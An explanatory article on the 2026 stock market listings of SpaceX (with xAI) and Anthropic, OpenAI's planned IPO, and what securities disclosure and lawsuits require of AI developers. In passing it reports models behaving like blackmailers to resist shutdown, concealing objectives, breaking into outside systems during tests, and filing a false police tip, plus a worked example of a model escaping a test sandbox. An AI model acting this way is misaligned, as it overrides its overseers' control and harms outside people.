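# Initial public offerings of frontier AI developers: what a stock market listing changes in how they are governed

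## Which frontier AI developers have gone public, and what does going public involve?

An initial public offering (IPO), or listing, is the first sale of a company's shares to the public. The shares then trade on a stock exchange, where anyone can buy them. The company must keep publishing its accounts and can be taken to court over what it publishes.

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Google went public in 2004 and Meta in 2012, long before either built such models. SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI, listed in June 2026, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, followed on 19 November. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has filed its first papers for a listing but remains private.

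The main reason for going public is the cost of computing power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, first raised the idea publicly in autumn 2025, when he called an IPO the "most likely path" for a company of its size and capital needs, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, argued the following April that public markets are much bigger than private ones, which matters if computing power decides who wins. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz put Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand.

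### What the three companies were before

SpaceX was founded in 2002 and is an ordinary Texas corporation, with no stated purpose that its directors must weigh against profit. By the time it filed to go public, Elon Musk had merged several other businesses into it. Its AI division came from xAI, which merged into SpaceX in February 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put the company's value at $800 billion the year before and $1.25 trillion after the merger. Fortune (2026) reported that the satellite internet service Starlink brought in more than two-thirds of revenue, while the space and AI divisions both lost money.

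Musk controlled SpaceX through dual-class shares, a structure that gives some shares more votes than others, usually so that founders can keep control. SpaceX's Class A shares, the kind it sold to the public, carry one vote each, and its Class B shares carry ten. Musk held 12.3% of the Class A shares and 93.6% of the Class B shares, which investingLive (2026) calculated from the filing as 85.1% of all votes, enough to choose the board.

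A group of OpenAI leaders left to found Anthropic in 2021. It is a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that benefit as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity." Amazon and Google were large investors, and Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* put Amazon's total commitment at up to $33 billion. But the power to choose a majority of the board belonged to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which had five trustees with no financial stake in the company and held a special class of stock for this purpose.

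OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2025 it reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation (PBC), which the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still controls. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, had sued to undo the conversion and remove Sam Altman. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case, which cleared one obstacle to a listing. Two months earlier, a $122 billion funding round had valued the company at $852 billion.

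A controlled company is a listed company in which one person or group holds more than half the votes for directors. Stock exchanges excuse controlled companies from some rules, including the requirement for a majority of independent directors. SpaceX and Anthropic both listed as controlled companies. Elon Musk already held a majority of SpaceX's votes. Anthropic's seven co-founders gained their majority as part of the IPO, when a company they own received a single new share that carries 50.1% of the general vote.

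### From confidential draft to first trade

A company starts by sending a draft of Form S-1, the registration document for a share sale, to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which reviews what companies disclose to investors. The main part of the S-1 is the prospectus, which investors will eventually read, but the draft is not public at this stage. When Anthropic submitted its draft on 1 June 2026, it published two short paragraphs describing the step as giving it the option to go public after the review. Drafts can be quite unfinished. SpaceX's draft, which has since been made public, leaves the name of the stock exchange blank.

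SEC staff then check whether the draft's disclosure is complete and clear and send back comments, and the company revises it. They do not judge whether the shares are worth buying. The cover of Anthropic's S-1 carries the standard warning that no regulator has approved the securities or vouched for the prospectus, and telling investors otherwise is a crime. Investors therefore have to judge a company's value themselves. The research firm Morningstar valued SpaceX at $780 billion days before it listed at an asking value of $1.75 trillion, according to Tech Times' *SpaceX IPO Opens Friday at 94 Times Sales* (2026). The SEC's review could not settle which figure was more accurate.

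Next, under SEC procedure, the company must publish the S-1 and every earlier confidential draft at least 15 days before the roadshow, the round of meetings at which executives and their banks pitch the shares to large investors (AllMind, *Anthropic IPO Preview*). SpaceX waited the minimum 15 days. It published on 20 May and opened its roadshow on 4 June (SpaceX, *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Launch of Initial Public Offering*, 2026). Anthropic published on 26 October, so its roadshow could not begin before 10 November (FutureSearch, 2026).

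The timetable determines how long outsiders have to scrutinise a listing before trading begins. The SEC had Anthropic's listing documents for nearly five months before the public saw them. The public then had 24 days until the first trade. SpaceX's schedule allowed 23 days.

Companies amend an S-1 to fill in what the first public version left out. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) left the number of shares and the price blank. Two weeks later, its *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026) offered 555,555,555 shares at an expected $135 each. Anthropic's S-1 contained accounts up to 30 June. Under SEC rules those would go stale on 12 November, so FutureSearch concluded that the company would have to add its third-quarter results before selling any shares. Some critics had suspected Anthropic of hiding a weak quarter. Mowshowitz disagreed, arguing that 26 days was too short to prepare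 full accounts to the standard an S-1 requires, and he expected the figures in the next amendment.

On the last evening, the company and its underwriters, the banks that buy the new shares and resell them to investors, set the final price. The SEC declares the registration effective, and no shares can legally be sold before then. For Anthropic this happened on 18 November, at $83 a share. Underwriters also get an option to buy extra shares at the offer price for a limited time, usually up to 15% of the offering. Both companies granted the full 15%.

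Trading starts the next day, at prices set by supply and demand. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026) and closed at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). The company had sold them at $83, so the gain went to the investors who had received shares the night before, not to Anthropic.

People who held shares before an IPO usually agree to a lock-up, a period, typically 180 days, in which they cannot sell. This keeps insiders from selling large amounts of stock in the first weeks of trading. SpaceXChart's *IPO Details*, an unofficial tracker, used the planned first trading date to calculate that SpaceX's lock-up would end on 9 December 2026. A lock-up of the same length would prevent Anthropic's insiders from selling until the middle of May 2027.

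From then on, for as long as its shares trade, the company must give investors quarterly accounts, an audited annual report and prompt notice of major events.

### Dates and sums

| | SpaceX | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidential draft | Spring 2026 | 1 June 2026 | Announced 8 June 2026 |
| Public S-1 | 20 May 2026 | 26 October 2026 | None yet |
| Offer price | $135 | $83 | |
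| Raised at pricing | $75 billion | $81.3 billion | |
| First trade | June 2026 | 19 November 2026 | Expected in first half of 2027 |
| Nasdaq symbol | SPCX | ANT | |

SpaceX filed first. When news of its confidential draft came out, CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX files confidential initial public offering* reported a possible value above $1.75 trillion, which would already have made it the largest IPO in history. SpaceX planned to price its shares on Thursday 11 June and begin trading the next day. Anthropic and OpenAI announced their own filings in the two weeks before that, while SpaceX was still seeking investors. OpenAI had not planned to announce its filing, but wrote, "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it."

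Anthropic's IPO broke SpaceX's record after five months. Press reports give different totals for the sale because they count different things. The $81.3 billion figure covers the 980 million shares sold at pricing. The underwriters then exercised their full option to buy another 147 million shares, which brought the total to about $93.5 billion when the IPO closed on 20 November, as Anthropic (2026) announced. Existing shareholders sold a small part of that stock, so about $91.6 billion went to the company.

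Alongside the public sale, Anthropic sold $26.0 billion of stock privately, at the same price of $83 a share, to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. The two sales totaled $119.5 billion. The seven companies supplied more than a fifth of that money, but their Class N shares have no votes except where the law requires them.

At the offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). In May, private investors had valued it at $965 billion.

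OpenAI's expected listing date has slipped. In June 2026 its banks, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, were working on a listing that could have come that autumn (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*). By August Friar was telling staff that it would happen in 2027, or sooner if growth held (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). Greg Brockman, the company's president, told a conference in early November that OpenAI expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). The latest report, from 1 December, puts the listing in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*).

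OpenAI is still raising money privately. In September it sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors showed less interest than it expected, and it now seeks no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. Stan reports that Altman said in the week of Anthropic's debut that demand for AI shares far exceeds supply, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's difficulty raising money. Investors may want shares they can resell quickly.

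In its June statement, OpenAI said the timing of going public involved tradeoffs and that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company." It did not name those plans.

### What people expect a listing to do

Once a company is public, Friar told the Associated Press, "people are checking your balance sheet, the SEC is governing you and so on." On this view, a listed company has to disclose what it could previously keep to itself, investors can sue if the disclosure misleads them, and shareholders get a vote. Some of this disclosure has already happened. SpaceX's prospectus gave the public its first official look at the company's finances, and Anthropic had to state on the cover page of its prospectus who elects its directors. OpenAI, still private in June, had not yet published how much money it was making.

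Others expect a listing to make the share price the company's overriding concern and to entrench insiders' control. investingLive said SpaceX's structure was designed so that going public "changes very little about who runs the company." Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's S-1 that the co-founders will largely run the company indefinitely. He also thought the document played down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety, because the company wanted to sound as normal as possible to investors. That is one reader's judgement of tone, and a prospectus is an unlikely place for candour about existential risk, but it illustrates the investor pressure that people with this view have in mind.

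The two halves of the second expectation fit together less well than its holders tend to assume. A founder with 85% of the votes can keep his job even if the share price falls by half. The price can govern such a company only by other routes, such as the value of employees' stock, the terms on which the company can raise its next $50 billion, or the founder's own fortune. Locked-in control also weakens the first expectation, since shareholders who cannot outvote the founders can rely only on disclosure and the courts. In the two newly listed companies, such control protects one man at SpaceX, which has no public benefit written into its charter, and seven people at Anthropic, which does.

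## What must a listed AI developer tell the public about its risks?

Outvoted shareholders rely on disclosure, but a listed company in the United States has no general duty to publish everything important that happens to it. It must disclose what certain forms require by set deadlines, and what it says must not mislead. Otherwise it can usually keep quiet. So securities law makes an alarming event at an AI developer public only when a form requires the company to report it, when the company is selling shares, or when leaving the event out would make something the company tells investors misleading.

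### The forms

Regulation S-K contains most of the SEC's disclosure requirements. Companies respond to them in the S-1 and again every year once they are listed.

The business section (Item 101) describes the company's products, its competitors and the regulation it works under. The risk factors section (Item 105) lists what could harm the company and its investors. Only material risks belong there, and generic ones go at the end. If the section is longer than 15 pages, the company must add a summary of at most two pages.

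Item 103, on legal proceedings, lets companies leave out a lawsuit for damages if the claim is no more than 10% of their current assets, so richer companies can omit larger claims. Anthropic had $131 billion in hand and could have left a $10 billion claim out of this part of the filing. The threshold does not apply to suits over something other than money. Anthropic is in court over the Department of War's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, and it warned investors that the dispute could do it "significant reputational harm" however the case ends, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

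In management's discussion (Item 303), executives explain the company's results and any trend they know of that is reasonably likely to change them materially. For example, Anthropic had to explain why it went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million in its third quarter. The main reasons were $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead, and a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

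After the IPO these questions return on a schedule, and a few new ones join them.

| Document | Deadline | What it adds on AI risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S-1 and prospectus | Before any shares are sold | Business, risk factors, lawsuits, management's discussion, audited accounts |
| Form 10-K (annual report) | 60 days after the year ends for the largest companies, 90 for a newcomer | All of the above, plus how the company manages its own cybersecurity |
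| Form 10-Q (quarterly report) | 40 to 45 days after each of the first three quarters | Unaudited accounts and material changes to the risk factors |
| Form 8-K (current report) | Usually four business days after the event | Only events on the SEC's list, such as a major contract, a departing chief executive or a material cyberattack |

Anthropic's prospectus included accounts up to 30 September, so the company does not have to file a quarterly report until May 2027. Its first annual report is due at the end of March. Until then, it only has to report events that trigger an 8-K.

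The chief executive and finance chief must personally certify each annual and quarterly report. They must also certify the company's disclosure controls, the procedures for passing information about problems from the staff who notice them to the people who write the filings. In 2021 the SEC penalised the title insurer First American because its controls had failed. Its security staff had known for months about a flaw that exposed customers' documents, but nobody had told the executives who were making public statements about it.

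An AI developer's engineers see far more odd behaviour than its lawyers do, so this duty may be one of the more useful ones that a listing brings, though it cannot help with behaviour that nobody has noticed. On 18 July 2026 a Claude model submitted a false tip in a Philadelphia murder investigation. *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) mentions the episode in its coverage of the filing. According to Fortune, Philadelphia police later complained that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report the false tip.

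The SEC may stop requiring quarterly reports. In September 2025 President Trump called for half-yearly reports instead, and the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said the agency would propose letting companies choose. Any change would require a final rule from the SEC. Under half-yearly reporting, a listed company with Anthropic's results could have published a first half that ended in a profitable quarter, and shareholders would have learned of the third-quarter loss only the following spring, as part of the full-year results.

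Another rule, Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure"), has since 2000 barred executives from tipping off favoured investors. If a senior official deliberately gives a material fact to a fund manager or stock analyst, the company must publish it at the same time. If the disclosure was unintentional, the company has 24 hours, or until the next day's trading begins if that is later. A chief executive who privately tells a large shareholder that the next model can do most of the work of the company's researchers has probably triggered the rule.

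Regulation FD does not cover disclosures to officials, journalists or anyone who has promised confidentiality, so a developer can still give an unreleased model to government testers without telling the market. Posts on social media can count as publication if the company has told investors which accounts to watch. The SEC settled that in 2013, after Netflix's chief executive announced a viewing record on Facebook.

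### When a fact is material

Most of these duties cover only material facts. The Supreme Court defined "material" in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a case about what a company left out when it asked shareholders to approve a sale to its largest shareholder. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. In other words, it must significantly alter the "total mix" of available information. The Court rejected a looser test that would have covered anything a shareholder *might* find important, because managers who feared lawsuits would then bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information."

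*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) extended the definition of materiality to the buying and selling of shares. Basic, a manufacturer, had denied three times that it was in merger talks when it was, and shareholders who had sold their stock in the meantime sued. The Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on its probability balanced against its magnitude.

For a company worth $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was at its offer price, a 50% chance of losing a customer worth $3 billion is an expected loss of $1.5 billion, or 0.1% of the company's value. A 2% chance of a government order that halves the company's value is an expected loss of $15 billion, or 1%, which is ten times as large. Judges weigh probability and size rather than multiply them, and the Court named no cut-off, but this is roughly how the test can require a prospectus to cover rare disasters.

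The same arithmetic raises the threshold for disclosure as a company grows. A $500 million accident would be a crisis for most firms. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, it is about 0.03% of the company's value, and the lawyers could reasonably decide that investors do not need to hear about it.

Human extinction fits the materiality test badly. The test concerns an investor's choice, and extinction would make shares in Anthropic and shares in a supermarket chain equally worthless, so the risk gives a buyer no financial reason to prefer one to the other. This is true even though the expected loss is enormous: Nolan notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Smaller catastrophes do give buyers a reason to choose between companies, because they could bring lawsuits, bans or a loss of customers to one company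 and not to others. Securities law is therefore much better suited to requiring disclosure of what a disaster would do to Anthropic than of what it would do to everyone else.

A company can lawfully keep even a material fact secret. *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) concerned a company whose subsidiary stored fuel oil. An international limit on sulphur was about to reduce demand for the kind it stored most, but Macquarie did not discuss this. When it later announced a fall in storage contracts, its shares dropped by about 41%. Moab, an investor, argued that Item 303 required the company to disclose a trend it knew about, and that its silence was fraud.

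The Supreme Court unanimously held that a pure omission is not fraud under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, though a half-truth, a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out, can be. Justice Sotomayor compared a child who does not tell his parents he ate a whole cake with one who tells them he had dessert. The SEC can still enforce Item 303, and the law on prospectuses is stricter about omissions, but after the IPO a private investor generally can't sue over an omission unless it made a statement misleading.

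The more an AI developer says about safety, the more statements it can later contradict, and Anthropic discusses safety constantly. The website The State of AI argues that the prospectus changed the legal character of Anthropic's warnings, because a company is liable for statements in a prospectus, whereas talk of existential risk used to have few consequences for the company and was good for its brand. That is right about the prospectus, but Rule 10b-5 also covers blog posts and safety reports that investors rely on, and Anthropic has had many more investors since 19 November.

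Courts have also become less tolerant of warnings that only say something could happen. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook for describing the misuse of user data as something that could happen when it already had. That ruling is probably one reason Anthropic wrote in its filing that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented."

### What Anthropic disclosed

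Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's filing, compared with 15,600 in Meta's when it went public. Part of the difference is probably that companies now write longer risk sections, since the quantum computing company Quantinuum's ran to 50,400 words. Much of Anthropic's text is about money, politics and competition. A Chinese analysis of the filing, 虎嗅网's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), found nine risk factors on safety. Six of these concern AI itself, including weapons development, cyberattacks, autonomous behaviour and self-improvement.

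In a cautiously worded sentence that made headlines, Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" that advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." It also described systems that might "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention" through misalignment, badly specified objectives or behaviour aimed at self-preservation.

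Other passages are more specific, and more useful to anyone trying to judge the company. Anthropic told investors that:

- its most capable models have shown abilities that could give meaningful help to people trying to build chemical or biological weapons;
- AI models, its own among them, have behaved in ways resembling blackmail, including in attempts to resist being shut down;
- its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work;
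- models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and the company's ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result";
- no single insurer, and possibly not the whole insurance industry, could cover the losses from a catastrophic AI accident.

The warning about insurance is the one that fits most naturally in a prospectus. Shareholders in an ordinary company can assume that insurance will cover part of the losses from a disaster. Here shareholders bear those losses themselves, up to the value of their shares, and the victims bear whatever the company cannot pay.

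Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Mills reported that in one case a model used a password it had discovered to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

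On 2 November, a week after the first public version, the company filed Amendment No. 1, which mostly updated the accounts but also changed the risk factors. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets its rules for matching safeguards to the abilities of its models, and one of the policy's thresholds is "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI." The company now wrote that, based on internal estimates and its expectations for future models, "we may imminently meet" that definition. It added that no current model had met the threshold and that it was still assessing the data, according to *Anthropic警示* (2026), a report on the amendment from the Chinese portal ifeng (凤凰网).

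In the amendment, Anthropic also admitted that it had failed in the past to notice promptly that its own research had sped up a great deal, and that it might again notice only afterwards. It said it did not intend to let Claude design frontier models on its own without effective human oversight, and that it was considering revising the policy to keep people in control of that work. The admission ought to be the most worrying part of the document for anyone relying on the policy, because a threshold doesn't protect anyone if the company only learns months later that it has crossed it.

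The company may have added these lines in November, after leaving them out in October, because of the rules about half-truths. A prospectus that treated self-improving AI as a distant possibility would have been hard to defend when internal estimates pointed to its early stages. SEC staff may also have asked for the change. Their letters to the company, which the agency won't release until mid-December at the earliest, should show whether they did. 凤凰网 mentions a less flattering theory, that the company added the lines to attract investors, because a firm on the verge of self-improving AI sounds like a good investment. All three explanations could be true.

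### What SpaceX disclosed

SpaceX's risk factors cover its other businesses as well as AI. The summary in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (2026) includes warnings about launch failures, collisions in orbit and injuries on the ground. Several entries cover the AI division, which is recently formed and which SpaceX is still integrating. The division's products and the social network X face changing laws in many countries, and the division's growth depends on power, water and chips.

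In the fuller text on computing, the company says that it buys all its graphics processors order by order, with no long-term contract with its direct chip suppliers, and that it relies heavily on natural gas to run its data centres. It also says that nobody has ever operated AI computing in orbit, which it plans to do at scale. Competitors and local opponents of data centres will find these details useful. The disclosures concern the supply of computing power, whereas the Anthropic passages that drew attention concern how models behave.

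Some of this difference comes from the companies' attitudes, and some from the materiality test. Starlink brings in most of SpaceX's revenue, so if an xAI model misbehaved and the AI division lost a tenth of its customers as a result, the effect on SpaceX as a whole might be too small to report. The same event at Anthropic, which sells little except Claude, would feature prominently in its filings. Google and Meta have always been in SpaceX's position, because their other businesses are far larger than their AI work.

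Outsiders can still follow what xAI earns and spends through SpaceX's accounts, even if they learn less about what its models do. Because Musk controlled both companies before the merger, accounting rules required SpaceX to recast its past results as though xAI had always belonged to it. SpaceX also reports the AI business as its own segment.

### A worked example: a model attacks an outside system

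A hypothetical developer has been listed for a few months. On Monday 1 February 2027 it tests a new model's hacking skills in a simulation that its engineers believe is sealed, but somebody has left an internet connection open. The model finds a password, enters a real company's server and copies the personal details of several thousand people. The engineers find out on Wednesday. When do investors find out?

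The 8-K is the fastest form, and since 2023 it has had an item for cyberattacks, Item 1.05. The SEC wrote that item for companies that are victims of attacks. It defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorised occurrence on, or conducted through, the company's information systems that endangers those systems or the information in them. The attack in this example ran through the developer's systems but harmed someone else's, so it does not appear to meet that definition.

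An intrusion at an outside host could qualify if the host stored the developer's own files, because the definition covers systems that the company uses as well as those it owns. OpenAI disclosed in July that one of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, as City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* recounted. OpenAI was private and owed no 8-K, but a listed developer with important files on that site would have had to consider whether to file one. A model might also tamper with the developer's own controls as it escaped, which would bring the case closer to the definition. The SEC has said that accidents can count as unauthorised occurrences, so the lack of a human attacker would not rule out disclosure.

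Even then, reporting is required only if the incident is material. The company must decide "without unreasonable delay" whether it is, and the four business days run from that decision, not from the discovery. A company worth over a trillion dollars would almost certainly decide that the theft of several thousand records was not material. A company can still report the event voluntarily under Item 8.01, the form's catch-all, which SEC staff have encouraged companies to use for incidents they consider immaterial or have not yet assessed.

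The other items on Form 8-K would require the developer to report only the incident's consequences, such as a large customer cancelling a material contract or the chief executive resigning. No item requires a company to report that its product has done something dangerous. If the victim is also listed and the theft is material to it, the victim must file an 8-K, so the public might learn of the developer's accident from another company's report.

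The annual report is due next, at the end of March for a company in its first year. If the victim sued for $50 million, the claim would fall far below the 10% threshold for disclosing legal proceedings. Management's discussion would cover the incident only if executives expected it to affect results, for example because regulators were restricting such tests. The company would most likely disclose the incident in the risk factors. After 1 February it could not safely write that its models "could" break into outside systems without adding that one had, though it might do so in a single sentence without a date or the victim's name. The quarterly report in May would add something only if the risk had changed materially since March.

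A listed AI developer would face closer scrutiny when it sold new shares or bonds. It must give buyers every fact the forms require, plus any other material fact they need to avoid being misled, and its banks question it before the sale. AI developers raise money so often that these sales may reveal more about their risks than scheduled reports do.

So a minor break-in leads to at most one sentence of disclosure, about eight weeks later. A major one, such as one that disabled hospital equipment or angered a government, would move the share price. The company would then almost certainly publish something within days, because executives could hardly speak to an investor without breaking Regulation FD. A wide range of incidents falls between these two, and they matter a good deal to people who study AI safety but hardly at all to the company's value.

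AI laws and codes have separate reporting rules that may cover the same event. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. Its definition centres on deaths and injuries, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their own developers to escape control, so a break-in that injures no one may fall outside it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers break-ins more directly. A developer that has signed up to its safety chapter, as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have, should report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model to the EU's AI Office within about five days. Both reports go to officials, who need not make them public.

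In the real cases, the companies told the public about the incidents though no form required them to. Anthropic disclosed its four incidents between 30 July and 9 September 2026 and published an assessment that judged the behaviour misaligned and reckless. It described the incidents again in its S-1 on 26 October. By the time of the summer disclosures, Anthropic had already submitted a confidential draft to the SEC and knew it would soon have to describe its risks, which may have encouraged it to speak first. OpenAI had also submitted a confidential draft. Nobody outside the companies can say how much the drafts influenced the disclosures.

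### What the filings added

Information about models often appeared elsewhere before it appeared in the S-1. In June, before any public filing, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic warned in a blog post that AI might soon improve itself without much human involvement, and wrote that Claude was producing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase (Fortune, 2026). The November amendment added the word "imminently," a named threshold and the company's admission that it had missed an earlier acceleration.

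Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months. In the 186-page August edition, it disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*. It also admitted that for eleven months it had let contractors exchange 133 million messages with its models while the filters against bioweapons were off, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported. Securities lawyers might well have called that immaterial, but the report was voluntary, so Anthropic did not have to limit it to material information.

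When publication is voluntary, the company chooses what to include and can stop publishing. Anthropic redacted an entire appendix of an earlier report. California now requires a published safety framework and a report with each new frontier model, but much of what makes Anthropic's reports valuable goes beyond these requirements.

A listing could lead a developer to disclose less about its risks. Anthropic warned investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation," and a cautious lawyer would advise the company to make fewer of them. The first risk report after the IPO will give some evidence, because readers can compare it with the August report and see whether it includes admissions like the one about the contractors.

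The new information in the filings was mainly financial. Investors had been valuing Anthropic at hundreds of billions of dollars without any public, audited accounts. The S-1 showed revenue rising from $41 million in 2023 to $4.59 billion in 2025, by 虎嗅网's account, and the cost of computing falling from 160% of revenue in 2025 to 48% in the first half of 2026. It also showed a net loss of $80.7 billion for that half-year, of which about $72 billion was an accounting charge caused by a rise in the company's own value. An auditor's opinion covers the annual figures but not the quarterly ones in the amendment.

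The computing commitments show the value of mandatory disclosure. The October filing left the total blank, and outside estimates varied widely. 虎嗅网 counted more than $530 billion, Mills $750 billion and Mowshowitz roughly $800 billion. The amendment put the total at $895.4 billion, including deals signed after September. Some of these contracts require minimum payments regardless of customer demand, and a default on one could trigger defaults on others. These obligations affect safety as well as solvency, because a company that owes this much has less room to hold back a model that its safety staff distrust, a pressure the public could not have measured before the amendment.

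Anthropic also had to describe its governance terms in the S-1 and warn buyers of their drawbacks. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* highlighted the warning that voting shareholders may find it difficult to replace directors and managers.

### Whose risks are these?

In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026), dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, accepts that the prospectus was unusually thorough in warning investors, but argues that a prospectus's job is too narrow. The filing presents job losses, rogue agents and catastrophe as possible costs to Anthropic, and mentions harm to everyone else only where it might cost the company money.

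He checked the filing against a register of 103 AI harms that he compiled with Oxfam. Anthropic mentioned overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentioned deskilling, the loss of ability in people who rely on a machine. The register's examples include a Polish doctor whose skills had eroded and people in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm had wrongly flagged. Most of the harms he cites did not involve Anthropic's products, so leaving them out of the prospectus did not breach the law, which has a narrow disclosure requirement.

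Chakravorti wants Anthropic to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement," setting out who checks the AI's work and whether those people have the time and authority to overrule it. Delaware law provides a legal basis for something like it, since it requires a public benefit corporation to report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has served its stated benefit and the people its conduct affects. He finds that Anthropic's disclosures of this kind describe effort rather than results.

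Mowshowitz makes the opposite complaint, that the filing plays down the danger. He writes that it raises extinction briefly and only in the passive voice, and treats the problem of aligning AI mostly as ordinary engineering. The wording supports him, since "concerns have been raised" is a strange way to describe the stated opinion of the company's own chief executive. Anthropic is direct about its business plan. On Mowshowitz's reading, the plan is to "close the loop," so that AI builds better AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so, even though the filing also presents self-improving AI as dangerous.

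The SEC posts the prospectus online for anyone to read, and the company is not allowed to give large investors a franker version in private. Legislators, safety researchers, rivals and the families of people harmed by a chatbot all get the same text as a pension fund. Within a day or two of the filing, ABC News had quoted the risk factors to a general audience and 虎嗅网 had analysed them in Chinese.

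This reply covers only what is in the document, not what the materiality test keeps out. Securities forms don't require a company to disclose a harm that falls on strangers and never costs the company much, however many people read the filings. Securities law also lets a shareholder misled by the prospectus sue over the misstatement, but it gives no claim to a doctor who has lost her skills or to the owner of a server that a model broke into, whatever the filing contained.

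## Who can sue a listed AI developer, and over what?

Shareholders can sue a listed company over misleading statements and keep what they win. They can also sue over how its directors run it, but any money from those suits usually goes to the company. The four kinds of lawsuit that matter most for an AI developer differ in how much stock a plaintiff needs and how much they have to prove.

| Lawsuit | Who can bring it | What they must prove | What they can win |
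| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Section 11 of the Securities Act | Buyers who can trace their shares to the IPO | A material error or omission in the prospectus, but not intent | Their loss, counted from the offer price at most |
| Rule 10b-5 | People who traded while a falsehood distorted the price | A material falsehood, told knowingly or recklessly, that caused a loss | The part of the loss that the falsehood caused |
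| Derivative suit over board oversight | A shareholder, on the company's behalf | Bad faith by directors, such as ignoring a known danger | Money for the company, sometimes new safety rules |
| Suit to enforce a PBC's duty to balance | Holders of 2% of the shares or, after a listing, $2 million of stock | An uninformed, conflicted or absurd decision | Most likely a court order, not money |

### A false prospectus

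Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration statement contained a material falsehood, or left out a material fact that the SEC's forms required, when the SEC declared it effective. They can sue the company, its directors, the executives who signed the statement, the underwriters and the auditors. They don't have to prove that anyone lied, and they usually don't need to have read the document.

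Directors and underwriters can escape liability by showing that they investigated properly, but the company cannot. In *Herman & MacLean v. Huddleston* (1983) the Supreme Court described the company's liability as "virtually absolute, even for innocent misstatements." This matters for AI developers because their staff don't fully understand their own models. If a prospectus misdescribes what a model did in testing, the company cannot defend itself by showing that it didn't know.

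Some of the most important sentences in an AI developer's prospectus are judgements, though, and the law is more lenient about those. Anthropic told investors that no current model had met its threshold for dramatically faster AI research. A later review might show that one had, but in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015) the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement merely because it turns out to be wrong. An opinion can still mislead if the company omits unfavourable facts about how it formed it, for instance that nobody had run the tests a reader would expect. Anthropic lowered this risk by adding that it was still assessing the data.

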